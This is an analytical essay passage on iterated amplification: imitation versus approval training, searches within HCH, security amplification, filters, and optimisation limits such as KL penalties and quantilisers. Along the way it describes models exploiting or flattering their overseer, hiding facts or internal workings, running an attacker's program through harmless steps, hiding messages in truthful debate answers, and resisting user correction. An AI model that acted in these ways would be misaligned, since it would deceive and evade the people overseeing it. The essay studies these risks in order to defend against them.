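They add that recognising an exploit may be easier than making one. A model might find a question suspicious even if it could not write one that works, just as a person may distrust a fraudulent letter that they could not have written. If so, self-knowledge could help the copies defend themselves more than it helps them attack one another. But the defence has to work at every node where a harmful question appears, and an exploit that spreads may need to succeed only once.

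## Does training by imitation remove the reward for exploiting the overseer?

A model may be able to make its copies fail without training rewarding it for doing so. Whether training rewards this depends largely on how developers distil the amplified overseer, a person working with copies of the model, into the next model. In *imitative amplification*, developers train the model to match the overseer's answers. In *approval-based amplification*, the model writes its own answers, and developers train it to earn high ratings from the overseer.

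### Matching an answer and earning a rating

The two methods differ in a single training step, where ∇ log p(A | Q) is the change in the model's parameters that most quickly raises its probability of giving answer A to question Q:

imitation: draw A from the overseer, then move the parameters along ∇ log p(A | Q)

approval: draw A from the model, then move the parameters along R(Q, A) × ∇ log p(A | Q)

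As before, R(Q, A) is the overseer's rating. The approval step is REINFORCE, a standard method that William_S uses to describe the reward version of amplification. Only the approval step uses the rating, so rating errors cannot affect a model that learns by imitation.

Suppose that only three plans for defending a network are possible, and that the overseer badly overrates one of them.

| Plan | How often the overseer writes it | Overseer's rating | Share of the model's answers after perfect imitation | Share after perfect approval training |
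|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Weak | 10% | 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| Persuasive but harmful | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |

Approval training ends with a harmful plan that the overseer would never have written. For this to happen, the model has to produce that plan at least once during training, and Wei Dai argued in reply to William_S that in a long run it eventually will. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, a run of 76,800 answers, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, will contain about eight exploits.

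### What the two methods converge to

Hubinger favours imitation partly because he can identify the system it leads to. Further rounds of training don't change the model once it gives the same answers as the amplified overseer, and the system that meets this condition is HCH, the tree of people consulting people.

In approval training, the person giving the ratings consults a model that has also learned to seek approval. The newest model maximises the approval of a person who consults the previous model, which maximises the approval of a person who consults the one before it, and so on down the tree. Training therefore need not lead to the answer HCH would rate highest. Suppose a person rating a network plan asks a copy whether the plan protects the routers. In HCH, the reply comes from someone trying to answer the question, whereas the approval tree uses a model that has learned which replies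 people like, so the rating at the top may depend on many flattering replies lower down. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about such a tree. He also warns that training for approval could encourage a model to hide facts from the person, or to obscure its internal workings if the person inspects those too.

No real training run reaches either end point, but Hubinger cares about them because developers will keep training more capable models on the same objective. If a perfect score is safe, training harder is less likely to turn a useful objective into a harmful one, although a model could still become unsafe before reaching that score. This argument has a gap because the imitation loss covers only the model's answers. A model could give perfect answers and still break into the computer it runs on while producing them. Hubinger would count every channel through which a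 model can act as part of its output, but a loss calculated from text does not measure the other channels.

Approval training has one advantage over imitation: people can often recognise a good idea that they could not have thought of. It might therefore produce better arguments than HCH would, but also bad ones that sound convincing. Developers would quickly notice bad ideas that failed when first tried. But Hubinger points out that if the failures took years to appear, approval training might look better than imitation for a long time.

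One possible compromise is for the overseer to write an answer first, then read the model's answer and score how similar the two are. If the scores were accurate, this would lead back to HCH. Hubinger doubts that this would solve the problem, because reading the model's answer may change the overseer's view of what counts as similar. A model might learn to write a different plan along with a convincing explanation of why the two plans are equivalent. Using a language model to score the similarity would not help much, since it would also have to read the main system's output. The ordinary imitation loss avoids this problem because a fixed formula computes it from the probability the model assigns to the overseer's answer, so nobody has to judge the model's output.

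Imitation can still create a subtler incentive. The copies' replies affect the overseer's answer, which the model then has to predict. Hubinger notes that a model that considered the later effects of its replies might simplify them, making them less useful, to make the person consulting it easier to predict. The imitation step above does not directly reward this, because it treats the overseer's answer as fixed, but a model might still do it if it had learned to aim at low loss over the whole course of training. Hubinger therefore wants the overseer to check that the model is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by its consequences.

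How developers use such checks also matters. In one of Hubinger's proposals, the amplified overseer inspects the model from time to time, and if it finds a problem, developers fix it or start again. In another, they train the model both to minimise the imitation loss and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This might steer the model away from deception before it starts, but it might also teach the model to pass inspection without being safe, because part of the training signal is again a judgement that the model can influence.

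### Searches inside the tree

The case for imitation is weaker if the overseer finds its answers by searching for whatever it approves of most. William Saunders (William_S) argues that imitation allows this by default. A person who is free to use any method might have copies of the model write and rate many candidate answers, for example to find the most convincing of a thousand arguments. A thorough enough search finds the answer that the overseer rates highest, and a model that copies it perfectly gives the same answer as a model trained on approval.

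Dai and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this did not sound like imitation. Saunders had put the search into the training step, whereas ordinary imitation would record the overseer's answers and train on them. If the overseer searched only a little, for safety, the model would learn the results of a small search. Saunders answered that he had in mind a person who could do anything they wanted. He agreed that developers could tell people to search only a little, but thought this might be hard without making the system less capable, and that someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

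Even a small search can become a large one over several rounds. Suppose that a fraction e of the copies' answers are exploits, and that the overseer compares n candidates and always prefers an exploit if there is one. The overseer then passes on an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. The next model imitates these answers, so its copies write exploits at the new, higher rate. After t rounds, the share of exploits is

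1 − (1 − e)^(n^t)

The table starts from one exploit in 10,000 answers.

| Candidates compared each time | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Comparing ten candidates in each of five rounds has the same effect as one search over 100,000. The table assumes perfect imitation and an overseer that never detects an exploit, so it shows close to the worst case. But while exploits are rare, their share still grows if the overseer picks an exploit more than one time in ten when one appears among ten candidates. Imitation without search doesn't change their share.

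Hubinger responds to worries about HCH by arguing that it consists only of people, whom developers can tell not to do foolish things such as running arbitrary programs. Saunders thinks this argument depends mostly on the instructions. He puts imitative amplification in the same class as approval-based amplification and debate unless the instructions also forbid searching through all possible texts for the one that gets the most approval. He thinks that writing such instructions while keeping the system highly capable could require a lot of further alignment work. He also points out that developers can restrict the reward-based schemes, for example with automatic checks that discard answers outside a safe class.

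Still, Saunders would use imitation as much as possible. If people can split a problem and solve it without a search, he expects imitation to be safer than approval or debate. But he worries that many problems may not be like this, including finding better ways to split questions than people already know.

### The cost of forbidding search

Dai's example of such a problem is building a secure code, which involves trying to break each candidate design. Under imitation, the overseer has to know how to divide up that attack, so it may be limited to methods that human codebreakers already understand. A search that tried new attacks and kept the ones that worked might find a weakness that nobody had thought of. Success is also fairly easy to check, since an attack either recovers the secret message or doesn't. Searching for the most convincing economic policy would be riskier, because the only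 available test might be whether the overseer was convinced.

HCH is easy to make safe if it does not have to be useful. Dai observed that people told to answer only simple arithmetic questions would form a harmless tree, so calling HCH safe means little without stating how capable the tree must be. Hubinger agreed and restated his claim. He thinks an HCH built from real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be unsafe. He also prefers to discuss HCH for a particular person, because nobody knows what odd instructions a given level of ability might require.

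This restatement makes the safety claim more plausible, but it removes part of the reason for using amplification. Developers who found their tree too weak would be under pressure to loosen the instructions, and letting people search would be an obvious way to do it. Yudkowsky makes a similar overall objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He says he cannot find one consistent set of choices that makes the whole scheme work, and that Christiano's answers to some of his questions seem to make other difficulties worse.

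In a separate exchange with Dai, Christiano argued that avoiding search during training would not remove the need for a secure overseer. He accepted that developers could limit the damage from reward training, for instance by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. But trying many actions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value is a good method, and he thinks a competitive system will have to use it once deployed. Amplification also strengthens whatever optimisation the people in the tree already do. Either process could expose any weaknesses in the overseer, so Christiano thinks developers must fix them anyway.

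Dai replied that the overseer's search is probably safer than the search in reward training. The overseer knows what the search is for, so it can decide how many candidates to try and avoid producing ones likely to trigger a flaw in its own judgement. For example, a person might safely compare a thousand slogans, but consider only three arguments about whether to trust the system and examine each one carefully. Reward training can't be adjusted to each case in this way, because its designers have to choose its safeguards in advance and apply them to every question.

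Dai's point is a good reason to prefer imitation when both options are available, but it does not fully answer Christiano. An overseer can adapt its search only to dangers it suspects. Christiano's main hope is *security amplification*, which aims to make harmful inputs several times harder to find. Dai had already taken that into account, and was worried that dividing a task into subquestions introduces new flaws, since it is a lot like programming and people make mistakes in programs. Christiano, too, has written that security amplification would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, leaving those that the learning process adds.

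### When the model cannot copy the overseer

Christiano has usually described reward training as the intended way to distil the amplified overseer. His *Against mimicry* gives one reason. It considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a "copycat" seems very safe because it should never do anything the user would not do, but it may be unable to do what the user does.

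In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. It would match the person's behaviour in 5% of trials if it always failed, and in none if it always stacked slowly. By many natural measures, then, the best imitation is to fail every time, although the person would much prefer a slow success.

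Some kinds of imitation have this problem less than others. A language model that learns by prediction can spread its probability over many answers, and it will often learn whichever human skills it can. But amplification makes the problem more pressing, because the model copies a group that is meant to become more capable than it is. Once the model cannot represent the group's reasoning, the closest copy may not be a good one. The model might reproduce the confident style of an expert answer without the reasoning that made the answer correct.

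Dai suggested that the overseer could learn to simplify its answers for the model, as a teacher does for a child. It could gradually make the examples harder and go back to easier ones when the model stopped learning well. Christiano had earlier worked out a more formal version in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, with three participants:

1. Hugh, a person, always performs the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
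2. Arthur, the AI system in training, knows nothing about the task and tries to make his work look like Hugh's.
3. Eva, a second AI system, looks at both pieces of work and guesses who produced which.

In the block-stacking example, quick stacking would identify Hugh, so he would learn to stack slowly. Arthur could then copy him, and Eva could no longer tell them apart. To help Hugh adjust, Eva would have to give detailed feedback or explain her guesses. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, adds that Eva can choose how she will judge before Hugh performs the task, so Hugh can study her method while he plans. Christiano expects something similar to happen informally whenever people train a system by imitation, because researchers choose which tasks to demonstrate.

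Christiano says that nothing in this game optimises for an effect on the outside world, and that all such optimisation comes from Hugh's decisions about how to do the task. However, Arthur still earns his reward by making Eva guess wrongly, so training pushes him to fool her. The scheme assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. If she had only the flat images that misled the evaluators of OpenAI's robot hand, training could reward Arthur for the same trick.

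Meeting halfway can also produce a system weaker than either participant. If Hugh could only walk and Arthur could only crawl, Arthur would learn nothing, because they share no way of moving. The method would need repeated rounds to build up from the abilities they share, and Christiano is less certain that this would work than he is about approval-based methods.

### Systems that aim for a high rating

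Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against designs in which an "actor" looks for plans that a "grader" will rate as highly as possible. If the goal is to make diamonds, an actor that is perfectly faithful to this design aims for the grader to predict many diamonds, rather than to make them. A plan that confuses the grader may achieve this better than any honest plan. Turner compares the actor to a child who wants only to be judged hard-working by his mother. The child works hard at first, but as he learns more about her, he finds easier ways to get the same judgement.

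The danger grows with the number of plans the actor considers. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best-rated of three plans will be overrated by a little less than one standard deviation, and the best-rated of a million by nearly five. Turner does not think people can build a grader that withstands a very capable search over all possible plans. He would prefer a system that values diamonds directly, because it would have no reason to look for mistakes in its own idea of a diamond.

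Shah accepts that the danger is real but asks what makes the alternative safer. Developers must still find a way to give the system the right values, and they can get this wrong too. If they accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, they may create a system that values pictures and pursues them skilfully. He adds that a grader need not be perfect, only good enough that the actor it grades cannot exploit its errors. Turner replies that values can be slightly wrong without causing disaster, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search through all plans. Shah still finds it unclear which kind of system developers should want.

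Turner's argument is about what a finished system tries to do, and he explicitly allows for using a grader in training. Approval-based amplification might produce a model that gives useful answers without taking ratings into account, just as a robot trained on human ratings might learn to do a backflip without learning anything about its judges. Turner's objection would not apply to such a model, but its training could still have rewarded answers that only looked good.

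### Imitation and reward in recent work

Recent training methods often combine imitation and reward signals. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of language models, describes how its developers first used reward training to improve a model at multi-step tasks. They then replaced the original demonstrations with the improved model's responses, trained a new starting model to imitate these, and resumed reward training on harder tasks. The method saves time, but the report does not test whether it is safer than reward training alone. It also illustrates a limit of imitation, because if reward training had found an exploit, the new model would learn it from the demonstrations even if it followed the imitation loss faithfully.

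Shah and colleagues lean towards approval over imitation in their 2025 safety plan. They want an oversight signal as good as that of a person who understood all of the system's reasons for an answer and could reflect on it without limit. Given such a signal, they think existing reward training may be good enough, though they see room for improvement. With a perfect signal, the choice between imitation and approval would matter much less, since there would be no errors to exploit.

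Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including arguments by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger. Their defence concerns the imitation of human beings, and it is appealing because a system indistinguishable from a person should be about as safe as a person. An amplified overseer is a harder case, because a tree of people and copies that runs large searches may give answers that no single person would.

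## Can the overseer be shown only inputs that it can handle?

The overseer has to read some input however developers distil its answers, and voting among copies does not protect it from a text that would mislead them all. Christiano proposes security amplification, which would make such texts several times harder to find. For example, a group of copies working for a day might be much harder to mislead than one copy that answers in a second. Developers could then distil the group into a new model that answers in a second, and repeat the process.

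Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack, because rounds take a lot of resources and automated attacks are fast. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 tries to find a harmful input for the original model. After 20 rounds, the attacker would need only 21,000 tries if each round added another 1,000, but about a billion if each round doubled the number.

Christiano hopes that a secure enough overseer could rate the results of a very large search without being misled. But he doesn't offer security amplification as protection against the model the overseer is currently training. During the distillation step in each round, the overseer needs a separate way to understand how the new model reaches its outputs.

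### Following one sentence through the group

Christiano's method for security amplification is *meta-execution*. The group stores everything it works on as short messages, which can contain pointers to other messages. A copy can pass on a pointer, or ask another copy about the message it points to, without reading that message itself. It can also open the pointer to read the message, start new copies, send them messages and reply to whoever consulted it.

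Suppose that an assistant for network staff receives the sentence "Close port 22 unless Maria objects." The group might handle it like this:

| What one copy sees | What that copy does |
|---|---|
| "What should the assistant do about message [1]?" | Asks another copy what kind of message [1] is |
| "What kind of message has the list of characters [2]?" | Asks other copies to group the characters into words, and gets back a list, [3] |
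| One word from the list, "unless" | Replies that this word joins an instruction to an exception |
| "An instruction [4] with an exception [5]" | Asks one copy what [4] requires and another whether [5] has happened |
| "The action [6], applied to the object [7]" | Asks separate copies about [6], which is "close", and [7], which is "port 22" |
| "Instruction [4] applies, because [5] has not happened" | Replies that the assistant should carry out [4] |

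No copy reads the whole sentence, and the copy that makes the final decision does not know that it concerns a port. The group also produces its reply in small pieces. Copies ask for the first character, then for the rest, and can break each question into a series of yes-or-no questions.

This takes many steps for six words. Christiano would give the first copy a budget of, say, a billion operations, which it shares with the copies it consults. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy with none left must reply at once. But the group can work down to single letters over several rounds. It might split a page into sentences in one round and sentences into words in another.

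### The argument from simple questions

Christiano argues by induction that splitting inputs makes the group harder to attack. Give every question a complexity, k. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that would make a single copy behave harmfully, and let k₀ be the complexity below which the group stops splitting questions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If k₀ is lower than k_A, every question that the group leaves whole is safe.
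2. When the group receives a question of complexity k_A, it splits the question into simpler ones. These are safe too, since no attack on a single copy is simpler than k_A.
3. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one copy.
4. Developers distil the group and repeat the process until the simplest attack is too complex for anyone to find.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking a person to come up with a question at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that they choose Q, then

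k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

A question with a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn at random has a complexity of about 20 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of random questions an attacker can expect to try before hitting the question. If every round adds the same number of bits, each round multiplies the difficulty of an attack by the same factor, as security amplification requires.

Splitting a question does not automatically produce simpler ones. Christiano supposes that, half of the time, the person picks a random question and then reports one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. This gives a lower limit on the probability of any subquestion Q′:

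µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Here Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′. Asking when an event happened is simple in this sense because the same subquestion helps answer many questions, such as whether the event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu.

Suppose that every question has 16 subquestions, and that 1,000 questions, each with a probability of one in a billion, lead to the same subquestion. Each question then has a complexity of about 30 bits, and the subquestion has a complexity of at most 25 bits. If only ten questions led to it, the limit would be about 32 bits, and the formula would not show that the subquestion was simpler than the questions. A subquestion must therefore leave out enough detail that nobody could easily guess which question it came from.

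The full argument has five requirements.

| Requirement | What Christiano offers |
|---|---|
| A procedure for splitting questions | Meta-execution, which he later judged insufficient on its own |
| A measure of complexity | The definition above, which he is sure is not the right one |
| Splitting makes every question above k₀ simpler | A sketch that works if subquestions leave out enough detail |
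| Copies answer every question below k₀ safely | A way to test this, and a guess that careful people would pass |
| The group behaves well if all its members do | No proof, and two ways in which it could fail |

All five remain unproved, but the fourth is the easiest to test. Christiano estimates that a person writing one test question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people could produce two million. He suspects that with a little deliberate effort they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random choice. Their two million questions would then be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random ones. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These figures are his intuitions about a careful, well-briefed person, not measurements.

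### Why meta-execution is not enough

Christiano gave no reason when he judged meta-execution insufficient, but his discussion of the fifth requirement suggests one. Harmful patterns may spread even among sensible copies, and the copies may also accidentally set up a harmful search.

Suppose a copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Together, these harmless-sounding questions make the group search for whatever behaviour scores highest on a rough description of the user's values. If the user tried to correct the description, the highest-scoring behaviour might be to stop them. Christiano would prefer the copy to ask what it should do *given its best guess* about the user's values, which allows it to consult the user and accept corrections.

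Saunders and Dai both knew Christiano's work well, yet both had to ask him what he meant by this example. People hired to split questions would probably miss the difference too unless someone taught it to them. Christiano expects people to avoid such mistakes mainly because he expects researchers to make theoretical progress on which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

### How small an input has to be

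Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a question, and can read as much of the input as time allows. A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only small pieces of any input, drawn from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to the original question and to every reply to a subquestion. The overseer can pass larger material to other copies of itself without looking at it.

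The limit is meant to keep the set of inputs small enough for developers to check in advance. An input of b bits can take 2^b forms, so each extra bit doubles the work. The table assumes that a person spends 30 seconds on each form.

| Size of the input | Possible inputs | Roughly equivalent to | Working years to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | Four lower-case letters | 4 |
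| 27 bits | 100 million | Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 400 |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 21 lower-case letters | 5 × 10²⁴ |

Ten people could check all 20-bit inputs in about five months. For 100-bit inputs, a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking every input also helps only if the checker can recognise a bad response.

Saunders points out that because the set of possible inputs is finite, developers could record a person's response to every input and replace the person with that lookup table. A low-bandwidth overseer can therefore do a task only if enough copies of a lookup table, passing messages to one another, could do it. In Saunders's view, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, and the system would learn those steps rather than really learning from people how to reason.

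Limiting what the overseer sees is meant to stop one misleading text from corrupting a copy that then corrupts others. Saunders concluded that Christiano's approach relied on low-bandwidth oversight, which made him more nervous about whether it would work. In a later discussion, Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided between low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth overseers.

### Tasks that do not fit into small pieces

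Dai gives translation as an example of a task that may not split into small parts. A fluent speaker can translate a French sentence on reading it, but can't list everything they know about French. They can use this knowledge only when they see whole sentences in context, so a group whose members each see a word or two can't use it.

Christiano accepts this loss and would keep splitting. After enough rounds, he writes, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, able to respond only to about the billion most common questions. He hopes these questions still contain a small core of reasoning from which a large enough group could work out the rest, including how to safely use outside experts such as human translators.

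Dai replied that the same problem affects the qualities that make the overseer safe. Understanding what a person means by a request and what would count as helping them may also depend on knowledge that people can't put into words. An overseer without this knowledge would take requests too literally. The system could try to learn these things from outsiders, but it would face the original choice again, because large inputs might corrupt these people and small ones would not draw out what they know.

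Christiano answers that misunderstanding a request is a failure of competence. He thinks the system can survive such failures if it treats its guesses as provisional and lets the user correct them. This makes the problem less dangerous, but it assumes that a very literal overseer can still tell when it is being corrected.

There is some evidence that an overseer can do more with small pieces of an input than one might expect. Christiano describes a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture. One debater might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about two lines that meet at a certain angle, and so on. If they still disagree at the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, which would suggest that a group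 could recognise a picture that no member had seen whole. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and a request for help has nothing comparable to a pixel that can settle a disagreement.

Christiano also suggested testing meta-execution with human volunteers. Experimenters would pick a simple idea and see whether a group could make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an attacker wrote the inputs. Such work does not seem to have become common. A later reader searched LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this discussion, and found one passing mention of security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

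### Harmful programs made of harmless steps

Christiano once offered a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach would fail. One entrant argued that meta-execution can protect every copy and still leave the group as a whole open to attack. The copies can run any computer program, up to the limit of the group's budget, by storing data behind one pointer, recording their place in it with another, and following rules for what to do next.

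Suppose an attacker sends a long document that describes a program in ordinary words. One copy is asked which step comes next, and another is asked what results from applying step [8] to the list [9]. Each question is easy, and an honest copy answers it correctly. But if the copies keep answering such questions, they will run the attacker's program, and its output will become the group's answer. Limiting each copy to 20 bits does not prevent this, because a single step can be smaller than that.

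The entrant doubted that developers could simply forbid the group to run programs, because systems often acquire that ability by accident. In one well-known kind of computer attack, the attacker controls only the order in which a program runs pieces of its own code. Those pieces, written for innocent purposes, are often enough to compute anything. A group flexible enough to answer general questions may be open to a similar attack.

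Saunders added that small views could make such an attack harder to notice. A person who read the whole document might see at once that it was an attempt to take control, but copies that each see a single step have no reason to object. For example, one copy may approve opening a file, another compressing it, and a third sending the result to an address, although anyone who saw all three requests together would suspect theft. Dai made a related point about ordinary mistakes. A programmer fixing translation software can read its output, see that a sentence makes no sense, and trace the error back. The group can't do this if none of its members ever sees a whole sentence.

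Splitting inputs therefore makes each copy safer but may make the group less able to detect an attack. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the attack. Showing each copy only a small part of the input should help against text that works by upsetting or persuading its reader, but may make it harder to detect a plan whose harm comes from how its steps combine.

### Arguments that convince at every level

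The group can also check its own reasoning by having one set of copies evaluate an argument and another set review the evaluation. The reviewers would see only a record such as "We accepted [x] because it follows from [a] and [b]", not the argument itself, and decide whether those steps justify the conclusion. If the evaluators had accepted the argument because of its emotive wording, the record should look weak. If one of the steps was faulty, the group could split that step further.

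Christiano noticed that an attacker might find a false argument that convinces its readers, then the reviewers who check the record it leaves, then the reviewers who check the record of that review, and so on. Further rounds of security amplification would not help against such an argument, so attacking the system would never be harder than finding one.

Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also wondered whether such an argument should count as misleading, since anyone it persuaded would, on reflection, approve of their reasons for believing it.

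But a false belief that every copy shares could have this effect. Suppose all the copies wrongly trust a certain laboratory's measurements. They accept an argument that cites the laboratory, and their reviewers, who also trust it, find nothing wrong with the argument. The conclusion is false even though each level has good reasons by its own standards. Reviewing the reasoning can't correct the shared belief, though new evidence about the laboratory might. How much this matters depends on whether a search for persuasive arguments would tend to find such beliefs, and reward training could well find them.

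### Filtering large inputs

Hubinger doubts that a low-bandwidth overseer could compete with other AI systems. He would rather deal with strange, specially constructed inputs through something like *filtered HCH*. People in the tree can still read large inputs, but a filter removes the unsafe ones. Such filters could work in several ways, each with its own weakness.

Developers could let copies communicate only through a fixed library of moves, such as "compare [1] with [2]" or "find the date of [3]". A copy might still read a long document and be misled by it, but it could not pass the misleading text on in its own words. It could still choose which moves to make, though. With 50 moves, there are more than six million possible sequences of four, and a sequence of permitted moves might amount to a harmful program.

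Designers could also restrict copies to passing on exact quotations from a source. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear there, so a copy could not invent evidence. This offers no protection if an attacker wrote the source. Even with an honest source, the copy decides what to leave out. There are about 75 million ways to choose five sentences from a report of 100, and some of those selections will give a false impression of the whole.

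A third option is to reject any input that looks unfamiliar. But a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of harmless messages would stop at least one message in 97% of question trees with 364 nodes, and the group would need some way to manage without the missing answers. A looser filter would let more attacks through. If it missed one harmful message in 1,000, a persistent attacker would need about 1,000 attempts to get one through.

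Another entrant to Christiano's prize pointed out that developers have to train such a filter before they know which questions later rounds will produce. Christiano agreed that the system would need a guarantee about inputs nobody can yet sample, and said this might be the most doubtful part of his scheme. He hoped splitting questions would help, because an unfamiliar question may break down into familiar ones. He also thought the system could tolerate most errors as long as it avoided a special class of very bad ones.

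Most of these filters would probably need a model to decide which inputs to let through, and that model would itself be a helper. If training rewarded the main system for messages that passed the filter and then misled the overseer, it would put optimisation pressure on both the filter and the overseer.

### True reports that carry a hidden message

Even if a filter admitted only accurate statements, the speaker could still choose which of them to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can use this freedom to convey a hidden message while still winning.

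They illustrate the idea with a search for any one marked entry in a large array. Suppose that both halves of the array contain the same number of marked entries, and that the searcher signals a secret "yes" or "no" by picking from the right-hand half 60% of the time for "yes" and 40% of the time for "no". Every entry it returns is marked, so every answer is correct. But after 100 such searches, anyone who counted how many answers came from each half could guess the secret correctly about 97% of the time.

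The main result concerns a debate about a long computation that involves chance. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next digit is a 1. The opponent can challenge a report, and the verifier then checks that step by drawing samples. Since samples give only an estimate, the verifier has to tolerate small errors. A debater with a secret can signal "yes" by raising every report by a small amount, Δ, or "no" by lowering every report by Δ.

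Holland and colleagues show that this barely affects who wins if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and sets how accurate the reports must be. Against an honest opponent, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the computation outputs a 1. The information revealed about the secret grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed a substantial part of the secret. With d at 150, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so revealing that much could take several million steps. The proof also assumes that no step is almost certain to give a particular digit.

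This is a problem for any scheme that checks small pieces one at a time, because a series of acceptable pieces can carry a message that no single piece contains. In a more concrete example from the same paper, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict on safety is correct, but the verifier may also form a view on maintenance that the debate never tested. The theorem is only about how much information the verifier receives. It does not show that a person would notice the hint or be influenced by it.

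As a partial remedy, the opponent could also challenge the average error over many recent steps. A shift too small to detect in one report shows up in the average if it always goes in the same direction. Catching a shift of 1/(16d) would take a window of 256 steps. With a long enough window, an unbiased debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who uses the shift wins less than 1%. The verifier has to do more work, and Holland and colleagues claim protection only against this particular strategy. A debater who raised some reports and lowered others, in a pattern known to the intended reader, might keep the average error near zero and still get the message through.

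## How hard can a helper be optimised against before its signal misleads?

Splitting and filtering inputs may still leave the overseer reading text that a search has selected, so developers can also limit how strongly the search selects. They accept that training will reward some of the helper's errors but try to stop before those errors outweigh the gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe such a limit as a consensus recipe for training on a learned reward. Christiano also wants a secure overseer, because he expects competitive systems to search for high-value actions anyway. But anyone who trains on ratings, including in approval-based amplification, needs to know how far to trust a limit.

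### Penalties, best-of-n sampling and quantilisers

These limits all start from a *base policy*, the model as it stands before reward training, which has usually learned by imitation. Let π₀(A | Q) be the probability that the base policy gives answer A to question Q, and π(A | Q) the same probability for the system after optimisation. The *KL divergence* measures how far the second has moved from the first:

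KL = average of log(π(A | Q) / π₀(A | Q)), with A drawn from π

The KL divergence of a model from its base policy is zero if the two are identical. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If a model always gives an answer that the base policy gave 1% of the time, its divergence is log(100), or about 4.6 nats.

In reward training with a *KL penalty*, developers charge the model for this distance. Training maximises

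average of R(Q, A) − β × KL

where R is the helper's score and β sets the price of each nat. If training succeeds perfectly, the result is

π(A | Q) = π₀(A | Q) × exp(R(Q, A) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra β of score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely, compared with other answers, as it was under the base policy. A smaller β therefore allows more optimisation.

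*Best-of-n sampling* needs no further training. The base policy writes n answers, the helper scores them all, and the developers keep the best. The KL divergence of the result is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 nats for ten answers and 3.6 nats for 100.

A *quantiliser* ranks the base policy's answers by score and samples at random from the best fraction, q. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes quantilisers as a form of best-of-n sampling, but best-of-n keeps the single best answer it has drawn, whereas a quantiliser treats everything in the top fraction alike. Each answer in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. For any harm that cannot be negative, it follows that

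expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base policy

This bound holds whatever errors the helper makes. If a bad network plan would cost a company $50 million and one in a million of the base policy's plans is bad, the expected cost is $50 per plan. A quantiliser with q at 1% could raise that to at most $5,000.

### One exploit in a million

The three limits are easier to compare on a single case. Assume that one in a million of the base policy's answers is an exploit, and that the helper scores it higher than any honest answer. Samples are independent, and each method works perfectly. For the KL penalty, assume also that all honest answers get the same score, so moving away from the base policy raises the score only by making the exploit more likely.

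| Method | Setting | Chance that the answer is an exploit | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | One sample | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 0.01% | At most 3.6 |
| Best-of-n | n = 1,000,000 | 63% | At most 12.8 |
| KL penalty | Exploit scores 10β more than honest answers | 2% | 0.2 |
| KL penalty | 13β more | 31% | 3.6 |
| KL penalty | 14β more | 55% | 6.9 |
| KL penalty | 20β more | 99.8% | 13.8 |
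| Quantiliser | q = 1% | At most 0.01% | At most 4.6 |

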